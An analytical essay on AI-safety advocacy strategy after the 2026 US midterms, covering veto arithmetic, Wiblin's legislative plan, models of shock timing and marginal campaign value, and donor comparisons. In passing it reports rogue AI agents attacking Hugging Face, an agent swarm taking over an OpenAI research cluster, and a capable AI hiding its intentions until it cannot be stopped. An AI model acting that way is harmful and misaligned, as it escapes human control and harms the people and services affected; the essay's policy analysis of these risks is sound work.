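Companies face much the same pressure to keep up with rivals as before. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI rewrote its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She also expects that companies that pause alone will fall further behind than they would now. If a rival's AI can do all of the rival's research, a one-month pause could set a company back by several months of progress.

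The incidents did not move the president either. On 22 September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. In Kingdon's terms, people had noticed a problem and several proposals were available, but the political support was missing, because some congressional offices were open to action and the White House was not.

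Some people changed their minds because of several developments rather than one event. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026), a writer who had become sceptical about AI progress explains why he now wants voters and their representatives to take control from the companies. He cites the rogue agents, AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems, and companies' decisions to train models whose reasoning people can't read. He compares the summer to a fog clearing. His account fits steady accumulation at least as well as it fits a shock, though the accumulation took only a few months.

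### The Congress elected in November

The elections changed the politics in Congress. On 4 December, the House stood at 260 Democrats to 173 Republicans (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The other two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). The final Senate result was 56 to 44 (CBS News, 2026, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*).

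An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, because with fewer the minority can filibuster it by keeping debate going indefinitely. Congress can override a presidential veto with two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
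| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A veto is harder to override in the Senate than in the House. Supporters would need a quarter of Senate Republicans, compared with about a sixth of House Republicans. They would also need every Democrat, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) describes a party that agrees that guardrails are needed but is divided over licensing, liability and taxation.

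Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that AI legislation is more likely than people expect and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome President Trump's opposition. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Afterwards he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Giella notes that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties, so Trump may have to reconsider.

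The result isn't much of a mandate on AI, though. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* mainly attributes it to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. In the NBC exit poll that MeriTalk cites, 65% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Republican senators, whose votes an override would need, therefore have less to fear from their own supporters if they side with Trump.

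### Wiblin's plan

Wiblin's advice for the next two years accepts most of this arithmetic. He thinks a strong AI bill might get 60 votes in the Senate but not 67, unless its sponsors weakened it until it did little good. He sees four ways for Congress to make progress despite the veto:

- **Popular measures.** Some safety measures might attract 70, 80 or even 90 senators. His main example is a law requiring companies to stop China from stealing their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, before they train more powerful ones. He also mentions chip controls and, with less confidence, whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and so-called kill switches.
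- **Must-pass bills.** A president can't easily veto the bills that fund the government and the military, so both parties bargain over what goes into them. Wiblin would use that bargaining to get proper funding for the federal AI testing centre.
- **Confirmations.** Senators can question nominees for posts that deal with AI, and delay or reject those whose views are far from the Senate's own. He considers this the least important of the four.
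- **Hearings.** Committees can make company staff answer under oath. Wiblin would ask what really happened when a swarm of AI agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, what evidence Anthropic has that further recursive self-improvement is safe, and whether any company has kept embarrassing test results to itself.

The last three depend on powers that Congress already has. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that the new Congress can investigate, fund, delay and refuse, but probably can't enact a different AI policy without the president's signature. Hearings will probably come first. In October, House Democratic committee leaders asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. They were in the minority then, but from January they can issue subpoenas.

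Wiblin doesn't think these measures will be enough. He believes companies need a slower race while their models are at about human level, so that researchers can test the models, check the work the models do and improve alignment methods. Without that time, he thinks it more likely than not that companies will build misaligned superintelligence that can hide its misalignment. None of the four routes slows the race much, except perhaps a rule that ties further training to better security. He also thinks AI could fully automate AI research as early as 2027, which leaves little time for popular measures to become stricter. He wants California to act immediately as a stopgap.

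He guesses that passing a stronger federal law will take another demonstration at least as shocking as the last ones. It could be an attack like the one on Hugging Face that interrupts services ordinary people use, or something as bad as a pandemic caused by AI. He thinks some people should work on improving policy now, for the direct benefit and for the experience and contacts, while many others draft excellent legislation for the days after the next warning shot.

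Until now, legislators have tried to make AI safer while interfering with companies as little as possible. But Wiblin thinks that after a severe enough incident, the public may want interference for its own sake. Most of the legislators who respond will know less about AI than today's specialists, and will have to explain the law to angry voters in a few words. He expects the slogan to be "ban superintelligence".

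This plan gives both camps work to do. Incremental campaigners supply the contacts and partly established offices for acting quickly after a shock, and pause campaigners supply a bill that is ready. But the plan depends on the shock coming in time, people understanding it correctly and legislators responding with a good law.

### If the shock comes too late

The Irish Times article *‘I told you so’ will be too late* sets out three possible futures: fears about AI may prove exaggerated; a survivable disaster may force governments to regulate, as thalidomide did in Britain; or there may be a disaster from which nobody recovers. The article predicts that governments will do little before a disaster happens.

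The risk of waiting depends on how often survivable shocks occur and how quickly governments respond. Suppose they occur at random, *λ* times a year on average. Let *T* be the number of years before it is too late to act, and *d* the time governments need to pass and enforce a strong law after a shock. The chance that at least one shock comes early enough is

1 − e^(−*λ*(*T* − *d*))

If there is one such shock every two years on average, a year is left, and a law takes six months, the chance that a shock comes early enough to pass the law is about 22%. If a finished draft and a prepared agency cut the six months to one, the chance rises to 37%. With five years left, the same preparation raises it only from 89% to 91%. These numbers are illustrative, but preparing for a crisis seems to help most if time is short. Even then, it is more likely than not that no usable shock comes in time, which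 is a strong reason to keep asking for action now.

A survivable shock also requires an AI that reveals its intentions before it can succeed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were caught, but a more capable system might have reason to wait until nobody could stop it. Incidents could then become rarer as the danger grows.

### If nobody recognises the shock

In November, outages and attacks hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others. Giella reports that the incidents increased concern about AI, and that Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, warned of worse to come. The Trump administration insists the incidents aren't linked, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials had investigated.

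He may well be right. But campaigners who hope a disaster will change policy need the public to be able to find out whether AI caused it, and a government that opposes regulation has a motive to conclude that it didn't. The attack on Hugging Face had such a large effect partly because OpenAI and outside investigators published what the agents had done. The takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster may have been just as informative, but it has had less effect, and Wiblin complains that the company still hasn't told the full story.

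Disclosure laws are the small measures that matter most to the crisis theory. They determine what counts as an incident, who hears about it and how soon. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and the reports it does require are confidential, so it could do little to open a policy window. A federal rule that covered loss of control without requiring harm, and had an independent body publish its findings, might turn an event that officials could dismiss into a warning shot. Whistleblower protection helps expose incidents that a company would rather keep quiet. Even a campaigner who thinks gradual persuasion is hopeless therefore has a reason to support disclosure laws.

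### If the law that passes is a bad one

Lawmakers acting in anger can pass a ban before deciding what it covers. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, defines superintelligence partly as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A prosecutor would have to establish which humans to compare it with, which domains count and who measures the result. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Penalties that severe might lead careful companies to abandon harmless work, while careless ones might argue that their systems fell just outside the definition.

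The temporary pause seems to have a clearer boundary. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that it would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models trained with efficient methods, but it also covers more companies and ordinary products. Legislators could defend either number, but they are more likely to choose well in a quiet year than in the week after a disaster.

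Wiblin proposes doing the drafting now, which the Sanders and Casar bill makes easier because critics can already see its problems. Specialists could supply tests for the definition, a procedure for updating the threshold and a rule for ending the pause. The result would have to be simple enough for a legislator to explain, or a shorter and worse bill may pass instead.

### An early pause as practice

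Some people who want a pause soon would address the problem of timing by having governments pause once before it is essential, so that they know how. They reject the idea that advocates have a fixed amount of political influence to use on pausing and should save it for the most dangerous moment. On their view, a first pause would leave behind inspectors, legal powers and agreed definitions. It would also show voters who dislike AI but consider it unstoppable that their government can stop it.

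Like Elmore, they think campaigners need to ask governments for a pause long before the moment of danger. A treaty might not take effect until well after governments sign it, so even a pause that campaigners request early may come barely in time.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows that doing something once doesn't always make it easier to repeat. Governments learned to make and distribute vaccines quickly. They also imposed lockdowns that many people came to resent, and opponents had years to organise against the next ones. Practice probably helps when officials learn from it, the equipment and staff remain, and most people think the first attempt was worthwhile.

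A halt to frontier training would disrupt most people's lives much less than a lockdown. It could still get a bad reputation if only the United States stopped, China caught up and no danger became visible in the meantime. Opponents could then cite the early pause as one that gave up the country's lead for no benefit, and that could easily make another pause less likely.

Company pauses in 2026 provided a little practice at pausing. OpenAI showed that a leading developer can stop its largest run for weeks and then restart it. But it stopped alone and chose its own date for resuming, so governments learned nothing about checking a rival. They would learn more from a short joint exercise in which two or more companies halted their largest runs for two weeks and outside inspectors tried to confirm it. The exercise would cost far less than a national pause, and if the inspectors failed, people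 would find out before a pause depended on them.

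## How advocates estimate what their effort adds

An organisation with a million dollars could spend it on a practice pause of that kind, on lobbying for the FRONTIER Act or on a campaign for a treaty. It may think all three would do good, but it can't pay for them all, so it has to compare what its million would add to each, which is its marginal contribution.

To decide whether to work on a bill, an advocate has to compare what would happen if she helped with what would happen if she did something else. This differs from judging whether the bill is good, which means comparing a world with the law to a world without it. Even a good bill can be a poor choice if it is almost certain to pass, has no chance, or already has staff from twenty organisations working on it, because another lobbyist would add very little. A mediocre bill may be worth a week of her time if she knows the committee's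 lawyer and can get the worst clause removed.

### Dickens on weak rules

Michael Dickens, who researches AI safety groups before donating to them, considered both questions in his June 2026 essay on weak regulations. He doesn't expect such rules to do much directly about misaligned AI. Export controls may ease the race a little, and mandatory tests have a small chance of catching a disaster in time. But an AI able to kill everyone could fool its testers, and a rule that made companies shut down dangerous models would be much stronger than anything legislators have passed.

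The other benefits he describes come through later measures. He mentions a possible ratchet effect and the warning shots that disclosure might reveal. He also says regulators would learn from monitoring rules who can build advanced systems, which they would need to know to enforce a ban.

Dickens weighs these benefits against several drawbacks, including the complacency effect and the time that advocates could have spent on strong rules. Slower AI development also means fewer useful products, and strong rules would reduce their number further, but he thinks the loss is easily worth accepting. Company leaders say regulation could interfere with their own safety rules, which they consider more sensible. Given their records, Dickens finds it hard to believe they would do the right thing unprompted.

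He then goes through particular measures:

| Measure | How it might help | Dickens's view |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow foreign developers and ease competition, which leaves more time for safety work or a pause | The closest thing to a free win |
| A safety standards body | Spreads good practice, and settles who would oversee companies under a later law | Other countries could copy the British institute |
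| Tests for dangerous abilities | Show the danger, and could trigger a shutdown under a later law | Overrated, but among the better light rules |
| Published safety frameworks | Let the public press companies to improve them | A minor win, since most frontier companies already publish inadequate ones |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Tells governments what companies are about to train | Harmless, but he can't see what it achieves alone |
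| Whistleblower protection | Exposes dangerous behaviour inside companies | Another free win, with a small effect |
| Incident reporting | Shows policymakers what has gone wrong | Less promising than tests, because it depends on luck |
| Security against model theft | Stops rivals and criminals from copying the leaders' models | Very good if feasible, but rules that worked would hardly be weak |

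He probably overrates export controls. As he notes, they do nothing about the race between American companies. One reader also objected that they worsen relations between the countries that would have to cooperate on AI. If so, they could make a treaty less likely.

He seems to underrate advance notice of training runs. He accepts that governments couldn't restrict training without it, which makes it an enabling measure.

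Dickens would still put additional effort into strong rules, because he thinks weak ones alone are unlikely to prevent extinction and there may not be much time. He calls his arguments "far from definitive" and sympathises with people who think weak rules matter more now.

Dickens also points out that a public statement supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act did not undermine a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one. A group that spends most of its time on a global halt could issue such a statement with little effort, and many did. A few supporters may wonder why a group that wants a halt is praising transparency rules, but he expects most people to understand.

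The condition about competing bills is harder to meet in 2027 because the FRONTIER Act may displace state rules and compete with the superintelligence ban. A pause group could reduce the downside of endorsing the Act by supporting it only if states remain free to pass stricter rules.

### A simple model

Suppose a small campaign raises the chance that a bill passes by *q*. If the bill passes, it changes the chance of an adequate pause by *d*, which may be negative. It also cuts the risk of catastrophe directly by *r*, while an adequate pause would cut that risk by *V*. The campaign then lowers the risk by

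*q* × (*d* × *V* + *r*)

A campaign that asks for the pause directly, and raises its chance by *p*, lowers the risk by *p* × *V*.

For illustration, let *q* be 5%, *V* 20 percentage points and *r* 0.1 points. If *d* is +2 points, passing the bill lowers the risk by 0.4 points through the pause and 0.1 points directly. Since the campaign has a 5% chance of deciding whether the bill passes, it lowers the risk by an expected 0.025 points, or one chance in 4,000 of preventing a catastrophe. The table shows how the result changes with *d*.

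| Effect of the law on the chance of a pause (*d*) | Risk removed by the small campaign | Rise in the chance of a pause that a direct campaign needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| +2 points | 0.025 points | 0.125 points |
| 0 | 0.005 points | 0.025 points |
| −0.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| −2 points | −0.015 points | Any direct campaign that does no harm is better |

If the law lowers the chance of a pause by 0.5 points, that damage exactly cancels the law's direct benefit. If it lowers the chance by more than that, a more effective campaign does more harm, because *q* multiplies the law's net effect.

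An advocate who doesn't know whether small laws help or hinder a pause can use the average of her guesses. If +2 and −2 seem equally likely to her, the average is zero, and the campaign's estimated value is a fifth of what it would be at +2. Dickens seems to have become somewhat less sure that small laws help. In a September 2025 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, he wrote that weak regulation seemed to lead to strong regulation more often than not. Nine months later he called the results inconclusive. The experiments and treaties don't show whether *d* is positive or negative either, and its sign probably differs from one law to another.

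The comparison also depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks a pause would cut it by only 2 points would get 0.007 points of risk reduction from the same bill at *d* = +2, mostly from its direct effect. To match that, a direct campaign would have to raise the chance of a pause by 0.35 points, nearly three times as much as before. So two people can agree about how Congress works and still choose different campaigns because they disagree about how much a pause would help.

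### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include deadlines. If a law leads to a pause in 2030 but companies build the decisive systems in 2028, only the law's direct effect matters. An advocate should therefore count only pauses that would come in time when estimating *d*, and do the same for *p*, since treaties also take years.

It also treats *q* as fixed, although the first lobbyist on a bill usually adds more than the fiftieth. Dickens suggests, as a rough rule, that the value of more money may be inversely proportional to the amount already spent. In 2025 this favoured advocacy over research, since there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate, according to an estimate he cited from LinkedIn data. But audit campaigns and pause campaigns are both advocacy, so the estimate doesn't show which of them is more crowded.

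A failed campaign has no value in the model, but its staff may learn how a committee works, and legislators can reuse the draft bill, as Wiener did after the veto of SB 1047. Campaigns can also raise or lower each other's chances, so a pause campaign may itself change *q*.

Still, advocates who use the model have to specify where they disagree. Someone who calls a transparency bill useless may mean that it has little direct effect, that it won't lead to a pause, or that it will pass anyway. The first objection is about the bill's contents, the second is about politics, and the third is about how many other people are working on it.

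### ControlAI's budget

Campaigners seldom publish an estimate of their chances, but ControlAI did in April 2026. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour asked donors to pay for a much larger campaign. They think $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of winning an international ban within the next few years, and $500 million a year about a 30% chance.

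The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. About six more would work with state legislators. ControlAI would match its British work in every other G7 country and spend $16 million on advertisements that it expects people to see between 700 million and 5.3 billion times.

Even by ControlAI's own figures, each additional million dollars adds much less as the budget grows. The first $50 million of yearly budget adds 0.2 percentage points of probability per million, while the next $450 million adds about 0.04 points per million. A donor who looked only at the average would overestimate what an extra million adds to an already large campaign.

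The percentages also describe the total chance of success, so to use them as *p*, a donor has to subtract the chance that governments would agree to a ban without the money. She should also allow for several years of spending.

Miotti and colleagues say they arrived at the percentages "mostly by gut feeling", after thinking about six barriers:

- ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
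- Its estimates of what money buys, such as advertising views per dollar, have to hold.
- The approach has to work at this scale, and donors have to keep paying if it takes more than a year.
- The issue has to become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments have to understand the danger well enough that confusion doesn't make their ban ineffective.
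- The major powers, including China, have to join the ban, or its members have to be strong enough to deter those who stay out.

Small changes in these judgements greatly change the overall estimate. If ControlAI has a 68% chance of clearing each barrier once it has cleared the earlier ones, its overall chance is about 10%. At 50% per barrier, it is below 2%. People probably can't tell 68% from 50% by intuition for a kind of treaty that no one has negotiated before.

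The list of barriers also leaves out organised opposition, and this omission is probably the weakest part of the case. Miotti and colleagues argue that almost nobody wants superintelligence to kill them, so their campaign doesn't have to outspend an opponent as campaigns on abortion or marijuana do. But a company can oppose the campaign without favouring extinction. It can argue that the danger is remote or that China will carry on, and it can pay to repeat this to every voter ControlAI reaches.

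Donors can still put the estimate into the model. If $50 million raises the chance of a pause by 10 points, and smaller sums work in proportion, the 0.125 points needed to match the small campaign at *d* = +2 would cost $625,000. Supporters of the bill would do better only if their campaign cost less than that, or less than $6.25 million if ControlAI's estimate is ten times too optimistic.

ControlAI's record is evidence about the early steps. With about one member of staff, it briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. In Britain, half the lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign statement, which asks for binding regulation rather than a ban. So politicians will listen to people who talk about extinction, and many will sign something afterwards. But we can't infer much from this about whether China would join a treaty.

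### How donors compare groups

Estimates are better when the question is narrower. In October 2025, Eric Neyman calculated how much donations could help the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. Dickens (2025) rebuilt the calculation in *Epistemic Spot Check*. A donation changes the result only if Bores would otherwise narrowly finish second. Neyman put the cost of an extra vote at $300, doubled the value of early donations because they attract other supporters, and subtracted 10% in case opponents raised more money in response.

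Dickens thought the 10% was too low, and described both adjustments as "completely made up". His middle range for the cost of shifting the race by one percentage point ran from $36,000 to $380,000, a tenfold range even though researchers have decades of election results to learn from. The model also doesn't cover what happens after the election, so to compare Bores with a pause campaign, a donor would have to estimate which laws he would help to pass and how much they would lower the risk.

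One large funder explicitly considers how much each additional dollar would help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how twelve evaluators advised the investor Jaan Tallinn. Each evaluator estimated how useful money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. For example, the first $200,000 might pay for a lobbying group's only lawyer in Washington, while the next $200,000 might pay for a nicer office. Tallinn specified how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator, and software combined his preferences with their estimates to produce recommended grants. The round recommended a total of $34.33 million.

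The evaluators worked in three groups, which recommended very different amounts. The main group recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while a group concerned with freedom recommended $1,561,000. This gap may not reflect a disagreement about campaigning for a halt, because two of the six main evaluators, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, work at MIRI and may have stayed out of the decision. The same two groups were also far apart on Encode, at $12,000 and $504,000, though Encode does quite different work, including co-sponsoring SB 53. A donor can learn from these figures that experienced people disagree, but not which of the model's terms they disagree about.

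Dickens published his own comparison in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). His favourites among groups that accept tax-deductible donations included MIRI, PauseAI US and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers. He tentatively preferred ControlAI among groups whose donations aren't deductible. He doesn't expect pause advocacy to work, but considers it the least bad plan, and admits he has no strong argument for that ranking.

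He gives extra credit to groups that openly focus on extinction, because an outsider can't easily judge complicated lobbying. This protects him from groups that take safety donations and do something else. It also disadvantages an advocate who quietly improves an audit bill, however much she achieves, because the people who saw her work are mostly congressional staff.

Dickens's comparison shows that one more donor can matter even to a group with a large budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation seemed unlikely to run short of money, but someone there told him that its best opportunities depended on small donors, because the law caps gifts to its political action committee. Dickens also keeps most of his charitable money in a fund that can't support political groups, so for him MIRI and ControlAI weren't competing for the same dollars.

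### Who can claim a law

Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, Encode co-sponsored it, Anthropic supported it, and California's governor signed it. Each of them might say that California would have no such law without them. All four could be right, but a donor who added up their claims would count the same law four times.

A smaller example shows where the extra credit comes from. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing by itself, 30% with a team of lobbyists, 15% with a group of volunteers who call legislators, and 60% with both. Removing the lobbyists lowers the chance by 45 points, and removing the volunteers lowers it by 30. Those losses add up to 75 points, although the two groups together raised the chance by only 50. The total is too high because the calls make the lobbyists more effective, and each group counts that benefit.

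Game theorists can divide the 50 points with the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It gives each group the average of what it adds across every order in which the groups could have joined. The lobbyists add 20 points if they come first and 45 if they come second, so they get 32.5. The volunteers add 5 or 30, so they get 17.5.

This is a fair way to divide credit for past work, but it can mislead a donor who is deciding what to fund next. Paying the volunteers adds 30 points if the lobbyists' budget is secure, but only 5 if nobody is paying the lobbyists. She needs to find out what other donors will do before she can estimate what her own money adds.

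Advocates don't have these percentages for real campaigns. ControlAI counts public declarations about extinction or superintelligence that lawmakers make after it has briefed them, and had counted 21 in Britain. The number is hard to get wrong, but staff can still fool themselves about what caused the declarations. A lawmaker who agrees to a meeting may already be interested in the issue, and may have spoken out because of the news rather than the briefing. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and ControlAI says this work led to several parliamentary hearings. The witnesses included people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, whose earlier work presumably helped make the hearings worth holding.

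ControlAI could better estimate the effect of its briefings by meeting lawmakers in random order. If briefing all of Congress took three to six months, it could compare declarations by members it had already briefed with declarations by those it hadn't. Members talk to each other, which would blur the difference, and the comparison wouldn't show who deserved credit for an eventual treaty. It would still be better evidence than a count of what happened after meetings.

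For a law that has already passed, a funder could compare drafts to see whose wording survived, and ask committee staff which visits changed their minds. Advocates are not the best people to ask, because they remember their own meetings and seldom hear about anyone else's.

### Who should do which job

Dickens thinks that a policy advocate's choice between weak and strong rules depends more on her own situation than on which is better in the abstract. In the model's first set of figures, passing the bill lowers the risk by 0.5 points and a pause lowers it by 20. She should therefore work on the bill if she can raise its chance of passing by more than 40 times as much as she could raise the chance of a pause.

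Suppose a former Commerce Department official could add 2 percentage points to the bill's chances or 0.02 points to the chance of a pause. Her ratio is 100, so she should work on the bill. An organiser who could add 0.2 points to the bill's chances or the same 0.02 points to the chance of a pause has a ratio of 10, and should work on the pause. The two can be right to choose different jobs even if they agree on every fact about AI.

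ControlAI's Canadian employee shows that a person doesn't need a career in government to explain the danger to politicians. Drafting is harder to learn quickly, and Miotti and colleagues want a team of policy researchers and parliamentary lawyers for it because legal systems differ between countries. Someone choosing between these jobs can try one for a few weeks and see whether legislators reply or lawyers keep her wording. She will probably learn more from that than from another month of estimating *d*.

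Groups differ in similar ways, so each has a reason to specialise. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes but has worked only on the risk of extinction from superintelligence since the end of 2024. Its staff treat time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. This focus keeps its message clear and its results easy to count. The same rule would be very restrictive for an audit group that has to bargain over clauses.

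Diminishing returns also give donors a reason to fund both campaigns, even if they all agree about the politics. Suppose the first million dollars spent on a bill raises its chances by 5 percentage points and the second by only 1, while the first million spent on a pause campaign raises the chance of a pause by 0.08 points and the second by 0.04. Using the same figures as before, spending $2 million on the bill removes 0.03 points of risk, spending it on the pause campaign removes 0.024, and splitting it equally removes 0.041.

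Leicht expects employees who get rich when AI companies go public to put a lot of money into AI politics, where only a few established safety groups are ready to spend it. If all the money goes through those groups, he thinks it will look like an attempt to buy policy and provoke opponents. He also argues that a separate group without the existing groups' allies could have negotiated over the Great American AI Act. He doesn't blame the existing groups, because no organisation can pursue every political strategy at once.

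Specialising also has drawbacks. Two organisations need two sets of managers and fundraisers, and they may make different requests of the same senator's aide. Groups can reduce some of these problems by referring questions to each other. For example, if an aide asks a pause group how to define an incident, the group can refer her to people who have written such definitions. ControlAI says that with $500 million it would love to fund organisations with different approaches, provided they shared its commitment to honesty, openness and democracy.

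Division works badly when two groups disagree about whether *d* is positive or negative for the same bill. If one spends $1 million to pass it and the other spends $1 million to stop it, their efforts may cancel out and waste $2 million. They would often do better to find the clause they disagree about, such as one that overrides state laws, and work together to change it.
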